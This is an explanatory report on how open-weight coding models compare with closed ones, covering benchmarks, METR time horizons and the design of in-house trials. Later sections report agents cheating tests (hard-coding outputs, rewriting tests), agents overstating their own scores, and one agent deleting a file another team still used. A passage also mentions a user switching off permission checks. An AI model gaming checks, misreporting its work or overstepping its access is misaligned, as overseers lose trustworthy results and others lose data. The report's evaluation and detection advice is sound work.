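The most informative comparison is with Fable 5.1, which scored more than twice as high as K3.1 Pro, although the two models are level on Raschka's general index and spent similar amounts of time on these jobs. Fable 5.1's average attempt also scored higher than the best of K3.1 Pro's eight attempts.

Mercor's selection process probably doesn't explain the gap. The company rejected any task on which a frontier agent got two-thirds of the way to the ceiling, and it calibrated the difficulty on four closed models. If anything, this puts the closed models at a disadvantage. But the selection also makes OWE-Bench much harder than typical engineering work, and only eight of the 26 tasks are in software engineering. A team that mostly fixes small bugs should not expect one model to do three times as well as the other.

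Hidden test cases do not seem to explain the gap between open and closed models. Nearly every model scored 10 to 22 points lower on hidden cases than on the examples it could see, and the largest drop, 35 points, was for Gemini 4 Argon, a closed model. The models rank in almost the same order on both sets. A 10-point drop is a larger share of a low score, but long, difficult work could explain the results at least as well as fitting to the visible tests could.

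An open model can also do well on a test its developer has not seen. In July, Artificial Analysis tested Kimi K3 on AA-Briefcase, in which agents produce spreadsheets, presentations and interface designs from thousands of input files. The dataset is fully private, so leaked questions can't have helped. K3 had the second-highest rating at 1,543, behind Fable 5 at 1,574 and far ahead of Opus 4.8 at 1,347. The test covered office work rather than coding, and keeping a test private is only a partial defense because a developer can still train on tasks of the same general kind.

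GLM-5.4 is too new to judge. Z.ai launched it on November 23, 2026 for subscribers to its coding plan and said it would release the weights after safety work. Willison (2026), in *GLM-5.4*, tried it on his usual pelican drawings, which came out about as well as GLM-5.3's but don't show how well it codes. The best available clue is GLM-5.3. Z.ai claimed top-tier programming scores for that model in August, and it scored 11.8 on OWE-Bench. GLM-5.4 could perform quite differently because it has a different architecture, which passes text through some layers several times.

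### Why scores run ahead of usefulness

The most important reason is that models train on similar tasks. All of GLM-5.3's improvement over GLM-5.2 came from more reinforcement learning and artificial training environments, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026). The base model stayed the same. SiliconANGLE reports that a separate "judge agent" checked that each practice problem was solvable before GLM-5.3 attempted it, and that Z.ai also automated the rewards. Coding benchmarks consist of the same kind of automatically marked problem. This training is legitimate, because practicing on thousands of bugs with automatic tests makes a model better at fixing real bugs. But the model improves most on work that resembles the practice, and much of a programmer's job has unclear instructions and no automatic way to check the answer.

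Leaked questions are a simpler problem. SWE-bench Verified takes its tasks from public projects, so the real fixes are on the web and may be in a model's training data. Developers can search that data for test questions and remove them, but buyers usually can't check this because most open-weight releases don't include the data. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes an exception, a set of six models from a university lab in Abu Dhabi. The lab published the models' pre-training data, so anyone who doubts the scores can search it. It also explained how it removed benchmark questions, and it audited the models for ways of earning marks without doing the work.

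Mowshowitz thinks Z.ai distilled GLM-5.2 from Claude because the model often identifies itself as Claude and writes in a similar voice. If he is right, benchmarks full of common tasks will make GLM look closer to Claude than it is. A commenter on his post added that GLM probably also makes the same mistakes as Claude. If so, a team that has GLM review Claude's code would catch fewer of those mistakes than it expects. Nobody seems to have tested this, but it would be easy to try on a set of known bugs.

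Finally, most coding benchmarks judge a change only by running tests. If the online shop's tests covered only the checkout, an agent would pass without correcting the refund page. It could also pass with code so tangled that a reviewer would send it back. Passing the tests is therefore easier than getting a change accepted, so reviewers will probably merge fewer of a model's changes than its benchmark score implies.

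OWE-Bench gives some idea of how misleading an agent's own tests can be. On the software tasks, one attempt in seven passed every check on the visible cases and then scored zero on the hidden ones. In a company, the hidden cases are the ones customers run into. Agents that were given another hour and told to check each change against their current version kept their old work more often, but their results were no better. All fourteen models also overestimated their scores, by 21 points on average. An agent's report that everything works is therefore weak evidence, whether the model is open or closed.

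### Chip design, quantum software and a science gateway

Three studies compare open and closed models on work less common than web pages and Python bugs. Most of the open models in them are several generations old, so the results are better evidence of where gaps appear than of how large those gaps are now.

Yubeaton, Garg and Hegde (2026), in *Exploring the Agentic Frontier of Verilog Code Generation*, tested agents on Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. The open models, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-4.7, date from around the start of 2026. On easy problems, every model passed 62 to 71 percent of the time. Harder problems separated them:

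| Model | Type | Medium: passed | Medium: crashed | Hard: passed | Hard: crashed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Closed | 48.7% | 8.6% | 51.2% | 9.9% |
| GLM-4.7 | Open | 43.4% | 24.5% | 28.0% | 48.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Open | 32.1% | 45.3% | 36.0% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Closed | 15.7% | 41.2% | 8.0% | 36.0% |

GLM-4.7 was about five points behind Gemini 3.1 Pro on medium problems but 23 behind on hard ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older and cheaper closed model, did worse than both open models. The exact figures need some caution because the paper's overall pass rates, such as 22 percent for Kimi K2.5, are lower than its rates at every difficulty level, so it must count passes in two different ways.

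Much of the difference came from tool use. When the models received all the files at once and answered in one go, Kimi K2.5 solved 34 percent of the problems and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 37 percent. When they had to find and edit the files themselves, Opus rose to 43 percent and Kimi fell to 22 percent. GLM-4.7 ran the compiler about six times per problem, compared with 1.3 times for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but apparently made little use of the error messages. More structured instructions halved GLM's crashes on hard problems but didn't close the gap in correct answers. A company can fix only some of an open model's weakness by improving the harness.

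Software libraries that keep changing are another difficulty. *Benchmarking API Drift in LLM-Generated Quantum Code Across Successive SDK Versions* (Rasyidi and Faiz, 2026) tested models on 50 tasks that required programs for a particular version of Qiskit, a quantum computing library, using versions from 2023, 2024 and 2025. On average, 53.9 percent of the closed models' programs ran successfully on the requested version, compared with 31.4 percent of the open models' programs.

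That comparison is unfair to today's open models because it included none of the leading ones from 2026. The ten it did include ranged from Llama 3.3, released in 2024, to several small models. The best of them, Kimi K2, averaged 49.6 percent, just behind Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 50.7. The best closed model, Claude Opus 4.7, averaged 66.9. Nearly all of its lead over Kimi came from two of the versions. On the 2024 version the two models were almost equal, at 43 and 42 percent, while on the 2025 version Opus scored 85 percent and Kimi 50. A team whose software depends on recent versions of its libraries should test for this gap, though an agent that can read the documentation and run its code ought to do better than these models, which had to write each program in one attempt. A program counted as a success if it ran and returned something, so some of the successes may have been wrong.

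The closest result comes from *Evaluating Frontier-Model Agent Skills with Open-Weight Models in a Science Gateway* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026). The agents in this study built workflows, programs that split a scientific analysis into many jobs and run them on different computers. An AI judge scored the work from 0 to 1. Over repeated trials of 12 tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 0.820 and the older DeepSeek V4 Flash averaged 0.761. The difference of 0.059 is small, but its 95 percent interval (0.023 to 0.097) excludes zero. Kimi K2.6 was further behind at 0.670.

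The agents had detailed instructions and worked examples, which may be why the gap was so small. A model working with the researchers wrote the instructions and revised them when open models misread them. One open model put its files in the wrong place in all four trials because the instructions were ambiguous about the location. After a correction, it got three out of four right. The evaluation stopped before the workflows ran, so it didn't measure how many would have produced correct results.

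GLM-5.2 scored only 0.502 here, below even the laptop-sized Qwen3.8 27B. Its true level may be higher, because it had only one trial per task, and DeepSeek's score rose by 0.083 when the researchers repeated its trials. The researchers also found 82 faults in their own equipment that could have changed a score. Half of these had first looked like model failures, so a surprisingly low score deserves as much suspicion as a surprisingly high one.

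### A checklist for release announcements

- **Which closed model is in the comparison?** Look up its release date and whether a newer one is already on sale. Check the effort setting too.
- **Who ran the test, and in which harness?** Prefer an official leaderboard or an outside tester to a table assembled from several sources. Scores on a company's internal benchmark, such as Moonshot's Kimi Code Bench, are useful mainly for comparing its own models.
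- **Is the difference large enough to matter?** On a test with about 100 tasks, treat models within five points of each other as level.
- **Is the test saturated, and does it involve coding at all?** Ignore small leads on SWE-bench Verified, and look up the coding results behind any general index.
- **How does the model do on tests its developer didn't choose?** PortBench and OWE-Bench are good places to look. If there are no such results yet, take the announced score as the most the model is likely to achieve.
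- **Has the developer removed any abilities?** Moonshot deliberately reduced K3.1 Pro's ability to write working exploits, as Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains, which matters to a security team and would not show up in an ordinary coding score.
- **Can anyone download the tested model?** For GLM-5.4, as of November 23, the answer was no.
- **Does the test resemble the team's own work?** A high score on Python bugs is weak evidence about chip design, a library released last month or a job that takes all day.

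## How long a task an open model can finish

An open model that fixes most small bugs may still fail at a job that would take a programmer all day. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of task a model can finish at a given success rate and calls this the model's time horizon. Task length is the time a skilled person would need, not the time the model takes, which is usually several times shorter. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person two hours.

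### How METR estimates a horizon

Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method. METR pays professionals to attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and security, and averages the times of those who succeed. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an agent then tries each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results, in which the chance of success on a task of length *t* is

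success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *h* is the 50% horizon, and *β* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve passes through 80%, which is *h* / 4^(1/*β*). That is a quarter of the 50% horizon if *β* is 1, and less if the curve is flatter.

The 80% horizon is so much shorter than the 50% horizon partly because a long task offers more chances to go wrong. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) points out that a model with an 80% chance of completing each of three stretches of work has only a 51% chance of completing all three. If the risk of failure were the same in every minute of work, the 80% horizon would be about a third as long as the 50% horizon.

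The other reason is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. METR found that on tasks of roughly that length, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A given model also can't do some short tasks, so its average success rate reaches 80 percent only when the tasks are very short.

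The professionals METR timed had never seen the code before, so their times are closer to a new hire's than to a maintainer's. A fix that takes a maintainer 20 minutes might take a newcomer an hour, and the hour is the figure to compare with a model's time horizon.

### The latest results

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists the closed models' horizons from METR's data file, as it stood in October 2026. The last column is the 50% horizon divided by the 80% horizon. For Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model from November 2025, the table gives only the 50% horizon that METR announced that month.

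| Model | Type | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Open | About 54 min | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Closed | 4.9 h | 49 min | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | Closed | 5.9 h | 66 min | 5.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | 12.0 h | 70 min | 10.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Closed | 6.4 h | 90 min | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | Closed | 5.7 h | 54 min | 6.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | Closed, limited release | 17.4 h | 3.1 h | 5.6 |

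K2 Thinking is the most recent open model in METR's log of updates, which ends on May 8, 2026. Its 50% horizon was slightly shorter than the 59 minutes that Ord gives for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released more than eight months before K2 Thinking came out. Opus 4.5, released in the same month as K2 Thinking, had a horizon more than five times as long as K2 Thinking's.

The longest horizons are very uncertain. Only five of METR's 228 tasks took people 16 hours or more, and METR warns that measurements above that length are unreliable. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95 percent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's horizon. Cotra, who works at METR, adds that the times for long tasks are more often guesses.

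Cheating makes long tasks even harder to score. METR judged that at least 16 percent of the apparent successes on tasks over eight hours were illegitimate. It could not settle on a time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol because the result was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success.

METR published its newest results on November 20, 2026, in a post by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to a news report on the post, Faisal (2026), *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, GPT-6 Astra and other recent models have time horizons of about one human work week, and horizons are doubling every 3.6 months. Most of the human completion times in the new task set are estimates. The news report gives no figure for any open model.

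### Mozilla's eight-hour threshold

In September 2026, Mozilla used METR's data to estimate that open models were about 4.4 months behind, close to Epoch AI's average for general ability. It also estimated that closed models' horizons doubled every 5.5 months. In 4.4 months they would therefore grow by a factor of

2^(4.4/5.5) = 2^0.8 ≈ 1.74

On this estimate, closed models can finish tasks 1.74 times as long as open models can. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours, so an open model 4.4 months behind would have had a horizon of about 6.9 hours. Mozilla concluded that "under eight hours either model does the job" and that neither does past twelve hours.

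The 6.9-hour figure is calculated rather than measured, and it may be too high. Mozilla found that open models' horizons were doubling every 3.9 months. At that rate, starting from K2 Thinking's 54 minutes in November 2025, open models would not have reached 6.9 hours until about October 2026. K2 Thinking is only one model, and later open models may have improved faster than the trend, but nobody can tell from METR's published log whether they did.

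The two doubling times also can't both hold for long if the lag stays at 4.4 months, because open models would catch up if their horizons really doubled faster. Open models may instead have been passing through a range of task lengths where progress is easier. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) finds that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are nearly equally difficult for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

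The ratio of 1.74 is probably more reliable than the eight-hour threshold. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that doubling times changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, but that a plausible systematic error in the human completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A horizon of eight hours could therefore be as short as three and a half hours or as long as eighteen.

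The bigger problem with the threshold is that it counts a model as doing the job at its 50% horizon, where the model fails half the time. For a company that needs four successes in five, the relevant figure is the 80% horizon, which is 70 minutes for Opus 4.6. Dividing by 1.74 gives about 40 minutes for an open model with the same lag, so the two models are interchangeable at that standard only on tasks shorter than that.

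### A one-hour fix and an eight-hour job

A simple model shows how the same lag can matter more for longer tasks. Suppose that the chance of failure is the same in every hour of human work the task contains. A model with a horizon of *h* hours gets through *h* hours half the time, 2*h* hours a quarter of the time, and in general

success = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

For a current estimate, the table counts a work week as 40 hours and uses the 3.6-month doubling time. The lag in coding could plausibly be from three to nine months. Open models would have a horizon of about 22 hours with a three-month lag and about 7 hours with a nine-month lag.

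| Length of task | Early 2026: closed, 12 h | Early 2026: open, 6.9 h | Late 2026: closed, 40 h | Late 2026: open, 3 months behind | Late 2026: open, 9 months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 94% | 90% | 98% | 97% | 91% |
| 4 hours | 79% | 67% | 93% | 88% | 68% |
| 8 hours | 63% | 45% | 87% | 78% | 46% |
| 40 hours | 10% | 2% | 50% | 29% | 2% |

With the early 2026 horizons, the open model fails about four more one-hour tasks in every hundred than the closed one. If good tests and a reviewer catch the failures, someone has to redo four small jobs. On eight-hour tasks it fails 18 more in every hundred, and each failure wastes a long run and leaves far more code to search for the mistake. The same lag also produces a larger gap in horizons when the frontier moves faster. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, a lag of 4.4 months makes the closed model's horizon 2.3 times the open model's,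 instead of 1.74 times.

These percentages are only illustrations. If the failure rate were constant, every ratio in METR's results would be about 3, but for recent closed models the ratios are between 4 and 10. The simple model therefore makes short tasks look too safe. METR's own type of curve, fitted to the two horizons of Opus 4.6, gives success rates of 81 percent on a one-hour task and 56 percent on an eight-hour one. An open model with a 6.9-hour horizon and the same steepness would get 76 and 48 percent. The gap grows only from about 5 points to 8, so the lag lowers success rates more on short tasks and less on long ones than the simple model implies. Short tasks are still safer to delegate, mainly because their failures are easy to find and fix.

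Ord has since abandoned the idea of a constant failure rate and concluded that the rate falls as a task goes on. But Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that the curves cannot show this, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with its own constant failure rate, can produce the same curve as a falling one.

Work inside a company is harder than these curves suggest. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear instructions, and METR found that agents did worse on messier ones. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared estimates based on METR's chart with OpenAI's and Google's data on their internal research tasks. At 80 percent success, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's actual horizon and 41 times Google's. Faisal gives the actual horizons as 16 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. Those figures are for closed models, and routine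 coding may be easier than research, but an estimated horizon of several hours doesn't mean an open model can work alone for that long inside a company.

### Where long runs go wrong

After an agent has worked for several hours, an early instruction such as "don't change how gift cards work" may be followed by hundreds of pages of code and error messages. Mozilla cites a test in which a model has to find several facts scattered through a million tokens of text. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 89 percent of them, and the open DeepSeek V4 Pro found 41 percent. An agent that misses more than half of what it needs can easily redo finished work or break an early instruction.

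The user who had GLM-5.2 write a JavaScript engine saw it lose track of priorities in much the same way.

A model can do the same work less accurately when the task is even slightly longer. Zhao gave two open reasoning models tasks in which every step had a checkable answer, then asked for twice as many steps. In all four experiments, the models were less accurate on the first steps of the longer version, though those steps were the same in both versions. The largest part of the effect seemed to come from the longer lists of data in the prompt, even though they added only 144 tokens for one of the models. Zhao didn't test closed models, so they may have the same weakness.

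Open models do reasonably well on some long jobs. On FrontierSWE, whose projects are especially long, Mozilla lists Kimi K3 at 81.2 and Claude Fable 5 at 86.6, though most of the scores in that comparison came from the developers. The gap on OWE-Bench was much larger. Length alone doesn't determine how well an open model will do, and a low score on a long test may come from difficult steps rather than from the model losing track of the task.

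### Splitting the job

A team can avoid some of these failures by dividing a long job into short pieces and checking each one before starting the next. Without the checks, splitting doesn't help in the constant-failure model, since eight one-hour pieces at 90 percent each still have only a 45 percent chance of all succeeding. If a reviewer or a set of tests catches every failure and the agent gets one more try at each failed piece, the result depends on whether the second try is as likely to succeed as the first or tends to fail for the same reason.

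| Eight hours of work | Closed, 12 h | Open, 6.9 h |
|---|---|---|
| One unattended run | 63% | 45% |
| Hourly checks; half of the second tries fail | 80% | 68% |
| Hourly checks; each second try is a fresh chance | 98% | 93% |

In both cases, the open model with hourly checks beats the closed model working alone. The middle row is probably more realistic, because METR's results for GPT-5 show that a model often fails the same task every time. The checks are also less reliable in practice, and someone has to write the tests or read the code.

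A harness can do some of this automatically by running the tests after every piece and starting the next one in a fresh conversation with only the relevant files and a short list of rules. If long prompts are part of the problem, as Zhao's experiments suggest, shorter prompts should help even when the pieces are no easier. They won't help when the model doesn't know how to solve a piece, and better instructions alone didn't close the gap in the chip-design study.

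Some jobs are also hard to split. METR's example of a truly long task is debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts. Nobody can list the pieces in advance, and a fresh conversation would lose what the agent has learned. By contrast, METR counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, so an open model may easily handle a large migration made up of many small, independent edits.

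## Testing an open model on one's own code

Published scores can narrow the choice to one or two open models, but they measure performance on other people's code. A team can find out how those models perform on its own code by testing them on its own tasks, provided it sets the rules before anyone sees a result.

### Choosing the tasks

The best tasks come from changes the team merged in the past three months or so. The tester lists all of these changes and picks some at random, because developers who choose from memory tend to choose interesting problems. For each task, the tester restores the codebase to its state just before the change and gives the agent the original ticket, without anything the team learned while making the change.

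That copy must leave out all later history, or the agent may find the real fix there. It should also leave out other models' attempts. GLM-5.2 succeeded with the custom error pages after reading Opus 4.8's abandoned attempt at them, so the two models did not have the same task.

The team should then sort the tasks by difficulty and familiarity. The hours the original developer spent are a reasonable measure of difficulty. A task is familiar if it resembles plenty of public code, as building a form in a popular web framework does and changing the company's own pricing rules does not. Mowshowitz expects distilled models to do worse on uncommon tasks, and an average score can hide this. Suppose a model succeeds on 90 percent of familiar tasks and 50 percent of unfamiliar ones. It will score 82 percent on a sample in which four-fifths of the tasks are familiar, but only 70 percent on the work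 of a team that has as many unfamiliar tasks as familiar ones.

Rašić gave all three models in his web-application test the same specification, which is fairer than comparing impressions from different jobs. But each model built only one application, so he could not tell whether a better result came from a better model or a lucky run. His reviewer was also an AI model, which can find bugs but has no information about what a particular company's reviewers would reject.

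### Harness, effort and budget

Both models should first run in the same harness, to compare the models themselves, and then each in the harness that suits it best, to compare the products the team would use. If the open model keeps up in the first round but falls behind in the second, software from the closed model's developer accounts for much of the difference.

Cloutier and colleagues say the SemiAnalysis staff prefer Fable 5 to Kimi K3 partly because of Anthropic's products, such as Claude Code and Claude Tag, and largely because benchmarks differ from real work. The staff's preference is a good reason to run the second round, but it can't show how much each cause contributed.

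Using a shared harness is practical. Lambert found it very easy to connect GLM-5.2 to Claude Code. The combination worked for him, but he is one experienced user who did not run a second model on the same jobs, and he still meant to try other harnesses and providers.

Permissions need to match as well. One user quoted by Mowshowitz found that the default editing mode in the ZCode harness blocked GLM-5.2 from using a tool for controlling a web browser. He got around this by switching off the permission checks, which a team should do only on an isolated machine with no access to live systems.

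Giving both models the same effort setting may not be fair, because "high" can mean different things for different models. Z.ai recommends always running GLM-5.2 at maximum effort, and at that setting it roughly matched Opus 4.8 with thinking off on Arena's agent leaderboard, according to Lambert. Limits on money and time are easier to compare across models. The team might allow $5 and 45 minutes per task and count any run that reaches either limit as a failure.

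The limit should be on the total bill, because price per token is a poor comparison when models use very different numbers of tokens, as Dubach points out in *I Tried Kimi K3 Inside Claude Code* (2026). Customers can't always count the tokens themselves. *From Models to Services* (2026), a review of security in hosted AI, cites research showing that some services charge for hidden reasoning, which is often more than ten times as long as the answer.

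### Reviewing and recording

Reviewers should not know which model wrote a change. Someone else removes model names from commit messages, branch names and comments, and after the review asks the reviewers to guess which model wrote each change. If they guess right much more than half the time, they can recognize the models by style, and the team should trust the objective measurements more than the reviewers' opinions.

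A reviewer who has just read one solution will understand the second more quickly, so two reviewers can each take one version, or a single reviewer can alternate which model comes first. Reviewers should apply their usual standard and merge each change, send it back or reject it.

The team needs to record five things for each task:

- whether the reviewer accepted the first attempt
- the minutes spent on review
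- the number of corrections and the time they took
- the elapsed time from request to accepted change
- any defects that appeared later

Defects that would appear after release are difficult to measure in a replay because customers never use the code the model writes. The team can find some of them immediately by running the tests it has added since the original change. To find more, it can then run a pilot on new tickets, randomly assigning each ticket to a model, and check the bug reports three months later.

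Timing GLM-5.2 on one's own tasks would settle one of the disagreements Mowshowitz collected. Jeremy Howard called the model very fast and not too verbose, while the developer Theo warned that it writes so much that users wait much longer. Both could be right about their own tasks. Artificial Analysis gave GLM-5.2 a speed of 95 and Opus 4.8 a speed of 58, so GLM-5.2 should finish first unless it writes more than about 1.6 times as much text as Opus.

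Measured times are also more useful than estimated speed-ups. One Hacker News user's impression was that a local Qwen model gave a 5x speed-up and Opus 15x. These ratios make the difference look larger than it is. A job that takes 15 hours by hand would take three hours with Qwen and one with Opus, so Qwen would save 12 hours and Opus 14.

### How many tasks a trial needs

Suppose reviewers would accept 80 percent of the closed model's changes and 70 percent of the open model's in the long run. If each model gets its own set of tasks, the number of tasks needed per model is

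*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two acceptance rates. The 1.96 keeps the risk of announcing a difference between two equally good models at 5 percent. The 0.84 gives the trial an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference if it is real, which statisticians call its power. For 80 and 70 percent, this gives

*n* = 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.21) / 0.01 ≈ 290

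The trial therefore needs about 290 tasks per model, or 580 in all. Distinguishing 80 percent from 75 percent would take almost 1,100 tasks per model. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a more general formula that also covers several attempts at each question.

Running both models on the same tasks usually reduces the number. Some tasks are easy for both models and others are too hard for both, and neither kind helps to show which model is better. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends pairing as a general rule because it makes a comparison more precise at no extra cost. If *d* is the share of tasks on which exactly one model succeeds, the number needed is

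*n* = 7.84 × [*d* − (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

In every row of this table, the closed model's acceptance rate is 10 points higher.

| Only the closed model succeeds | Only the open model succeeds | Tasks needed |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | 14% | 290 |
| 20% | 10% | 227 |
| 15% | 5% | 149 |
| 12% | 2% | 102 |

The first row assumes that one model's success on a task is unrelated to the other's, so pairing does not reduce the number of tasks. The third row seems more realistic for two capable models. It requires about 150 tasks and 300 runs instead of 580 runs.

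Online calculators work correctly, but they are easy to misuse. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a common mistake in which users start from a figure that allows for random variation in only one model, then apply the reduction for pairing. This gives them half the tasks they need, or about 75 in the third row.

Repeated attempts at each task reduce the effect of luck, but ten attempts at one bug show nothing about how the model handles other bugs. Ten tickets from the same part of the codebase also provide less information than ten from different parts.

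Testing many models at once also raises the risk of a false result. Four models make six pairs, and if each comparison has a 5 percent risk of a false result, the chance of at least one could be about 26 percent. In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) offers a method for comparing several models that allows for related questions. He tested it on six open models and 1,497 shared questions, and concluded that claims about which model ranks higher are reliable only if the analysis accounts for both the number of comparisons and the fact that the models answered the same questions. A small team can simplify the analysis by comparing each candidate only with the model it already uses.

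### What 30 tasks can show

Many teams have time for only about 30 tasks. If reviewers accept 24 of the closed model's changes (80 percent) and 21 of the open model's (70 percent), the trial has not shown that the closed model is better. Suppose the models' results differed on seven tasks, with the closed model succeeding on five and the open model on two. Two equally good models would split those seven tasks at least that unevenly about 45 percent of the time.

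A team that finds no significant difference between two models in 30 tasks hasn't shown that they are equally good. If the team accepts a model's work on 24 of the 30 tasks, the model's long-run acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from 63 to 90 percent, so the team may have missed a gap of 10 or even 20 points.

Thirty tasks are enough to detect a large difference between an open model and a closed one. Suppose the models' results differ on six tasks and the closed model wins all six. If the models were equally good, one of them would win all six only about 3 percent of the time. Thirty tasks are also enough to rule out a poor model. If reviewers accept only 12 of 30 changes, the long-run acceptance rate is probably below 60 percent, and a team that needs 80 percent can stop testing that model.

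Review time can give a clear answer sooner than acceptance because it is measured in minutes rather than as a yes or no. Suppose the open model's changes take six minutes longer to review on average, with a standard deviation of 12 minutes in the difference across tasks. With 30 tasks, the 95 percent interval for the average difference would be about 1.5 to 10.5 minutes.

Rare, serious failures are the hardest to rule out. Even if an agent wrongly deletes no files in 30 test tasks, it could still do so in as many as one task in ten.

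A sensible approach is to use the first 30 tasks to reject bad candidates and fix the setup, then run a larger trial on fresh tasks if the decision is still close. The team should decide the size of the second trial in advance, because adding tasks until a difference looks significant will eventually produce one by chance.

### Whether the provider is running the model correctly

An open model's poor result may be the fault of the inference provider. Two providers can advertise the same model but compress it differently, limit its output, or mishandle its tool calls. *From Models to Services* describes a mid-2024 audit by Gao and colleagues of 31 services from nine providers, all running Meta's Llama models. Eleven of the services produced outputs that differed measurably from those of the original weights. That audit is more than two years old and covers different models, so the share could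 be higher or lower today.

Kimi K2's performance has also been inconsistent across providers, according to Moonshot AI's *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"*, which offers a test focused on tool calls, the requests a model makes to search, edit or run something. The company released a broader version with Kimi K2.6. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* lists reference scores from its own service, such as 98.4 on a mathematics test averaged over 32 attempts, along with the exact settings. A customer can run the same test on another provider and check whether the scores are much lower.

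Companies that host the model themselves can run into the same problem. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes a developer's attempt to reproduce Kimi K2's nearly perfect tool calls on vLLM, a widely used program for serving models. Some calls failed because of the serving setup, including the chat template, which arranges instructions, tools and earlier messages into the text the model receives. Moonshot, which makes Kimi K2, then updated the templates. Anyone who tested the model before the update might have blamed it for errors caused by the template.

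Subtle degradation is harder to detect. *DiFR* (2025) compares a provider's outputs with those of a trusted copy, with random sampling turned off. In one study, it used about 500,000 tokens from each provider of a small Llama model, and one provider's results were consistent with the compressed format it advertised. A mismatch doesn't prove that a provider has degraded the model, because a harmless difference in the chat template can also cause one.

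Few teams need to go that far. Most can instead run about ten tasks on both the provider they plan to use and the developer's own service, using public code if company rules forbid sending private code to the developer. If the results differ widely, they should try another provider before rejecting the model. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) adds that hosts of the same model can differ in speed, error handling and the length of input they accept, and that their behavior can change over time, so the trial's records should include the provider and the date.

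### Broken sessions, loops and missed instructions

Other faults usually leave clear traces in the agent's log:

| Fault | How it shows | What to try first |
|---|---|---|
| An image reaches a text-only model | Every later request in the session fails | Turn off screenshots and keep image files out of the context |
| A failed edit call | The agent asks to replace text that doesn't exactly match the file, gets an error and tries again | Check the provider's tool calls, then try a harness with a different editing method |
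| A loop | The same command or edit keeps recurring with no new result | Stop the run at the time limit and check the recommended sampling settings |
| A missed instruction | The tests pass, but the change breaks a rule in the request | Repeat the run with a shorter prompt and the rule stated next to the task |

The lack of image input interrupted Lambert's trial, but a text-only model can still do well on visual work. One user told Mowshowitz that GLM-5.2 got a data dashboard right the first time, while Opus's first version was a mess even though Opus accepts images.

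Another user had fewer problems with loops in GLM-5.2 than in Kimi, but found its schedule unreliable because the inference service was flaky. One of typebulb's complaints about GLM was that it missed instructions. These users volunteered their opinions, worked on different things and knew which model they were using. A team can use their reports to learn which problems to watch for, but not to estimate how common each problem is.

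The team should count a broken session as a failure at first, because it would waste time in real work too. If someone finds a permanent fix, the team can rerun the affected tasks and report both results. Faults in the test setup can look like model failures, as they did in the science-gateway study, so reading the logs of failed runs is worthwhile for both the open and closed models.

### Agents that cheat the tests

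An agent can also pass the tests without doing the job. For the online shop's tax bug, it could make the function return 16 euros whenever the order is 100 euros with a 20-euro discount, or rewrite the test to expect 20 euros. Researchers call this reward hacking, and a team that counts only passing tests would record it as a success.

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave coding agents problems where such cheating was easy and compared three ways to catch it. An AI judge that reviewed the solutions was highly effective in unambiguous cases, and hidden tests added very little. The third method was to detect edits to the test files. A team can automate this by comparing the files before and after each run, but it still has to read the differences, since many legitimate changes add or update tests.

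The best recent comparison of models is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched on December 1, 2026. It shows how often 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space in shared storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

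| Model | Type | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Closed | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Closed | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Closed | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Closed | 8.0% |
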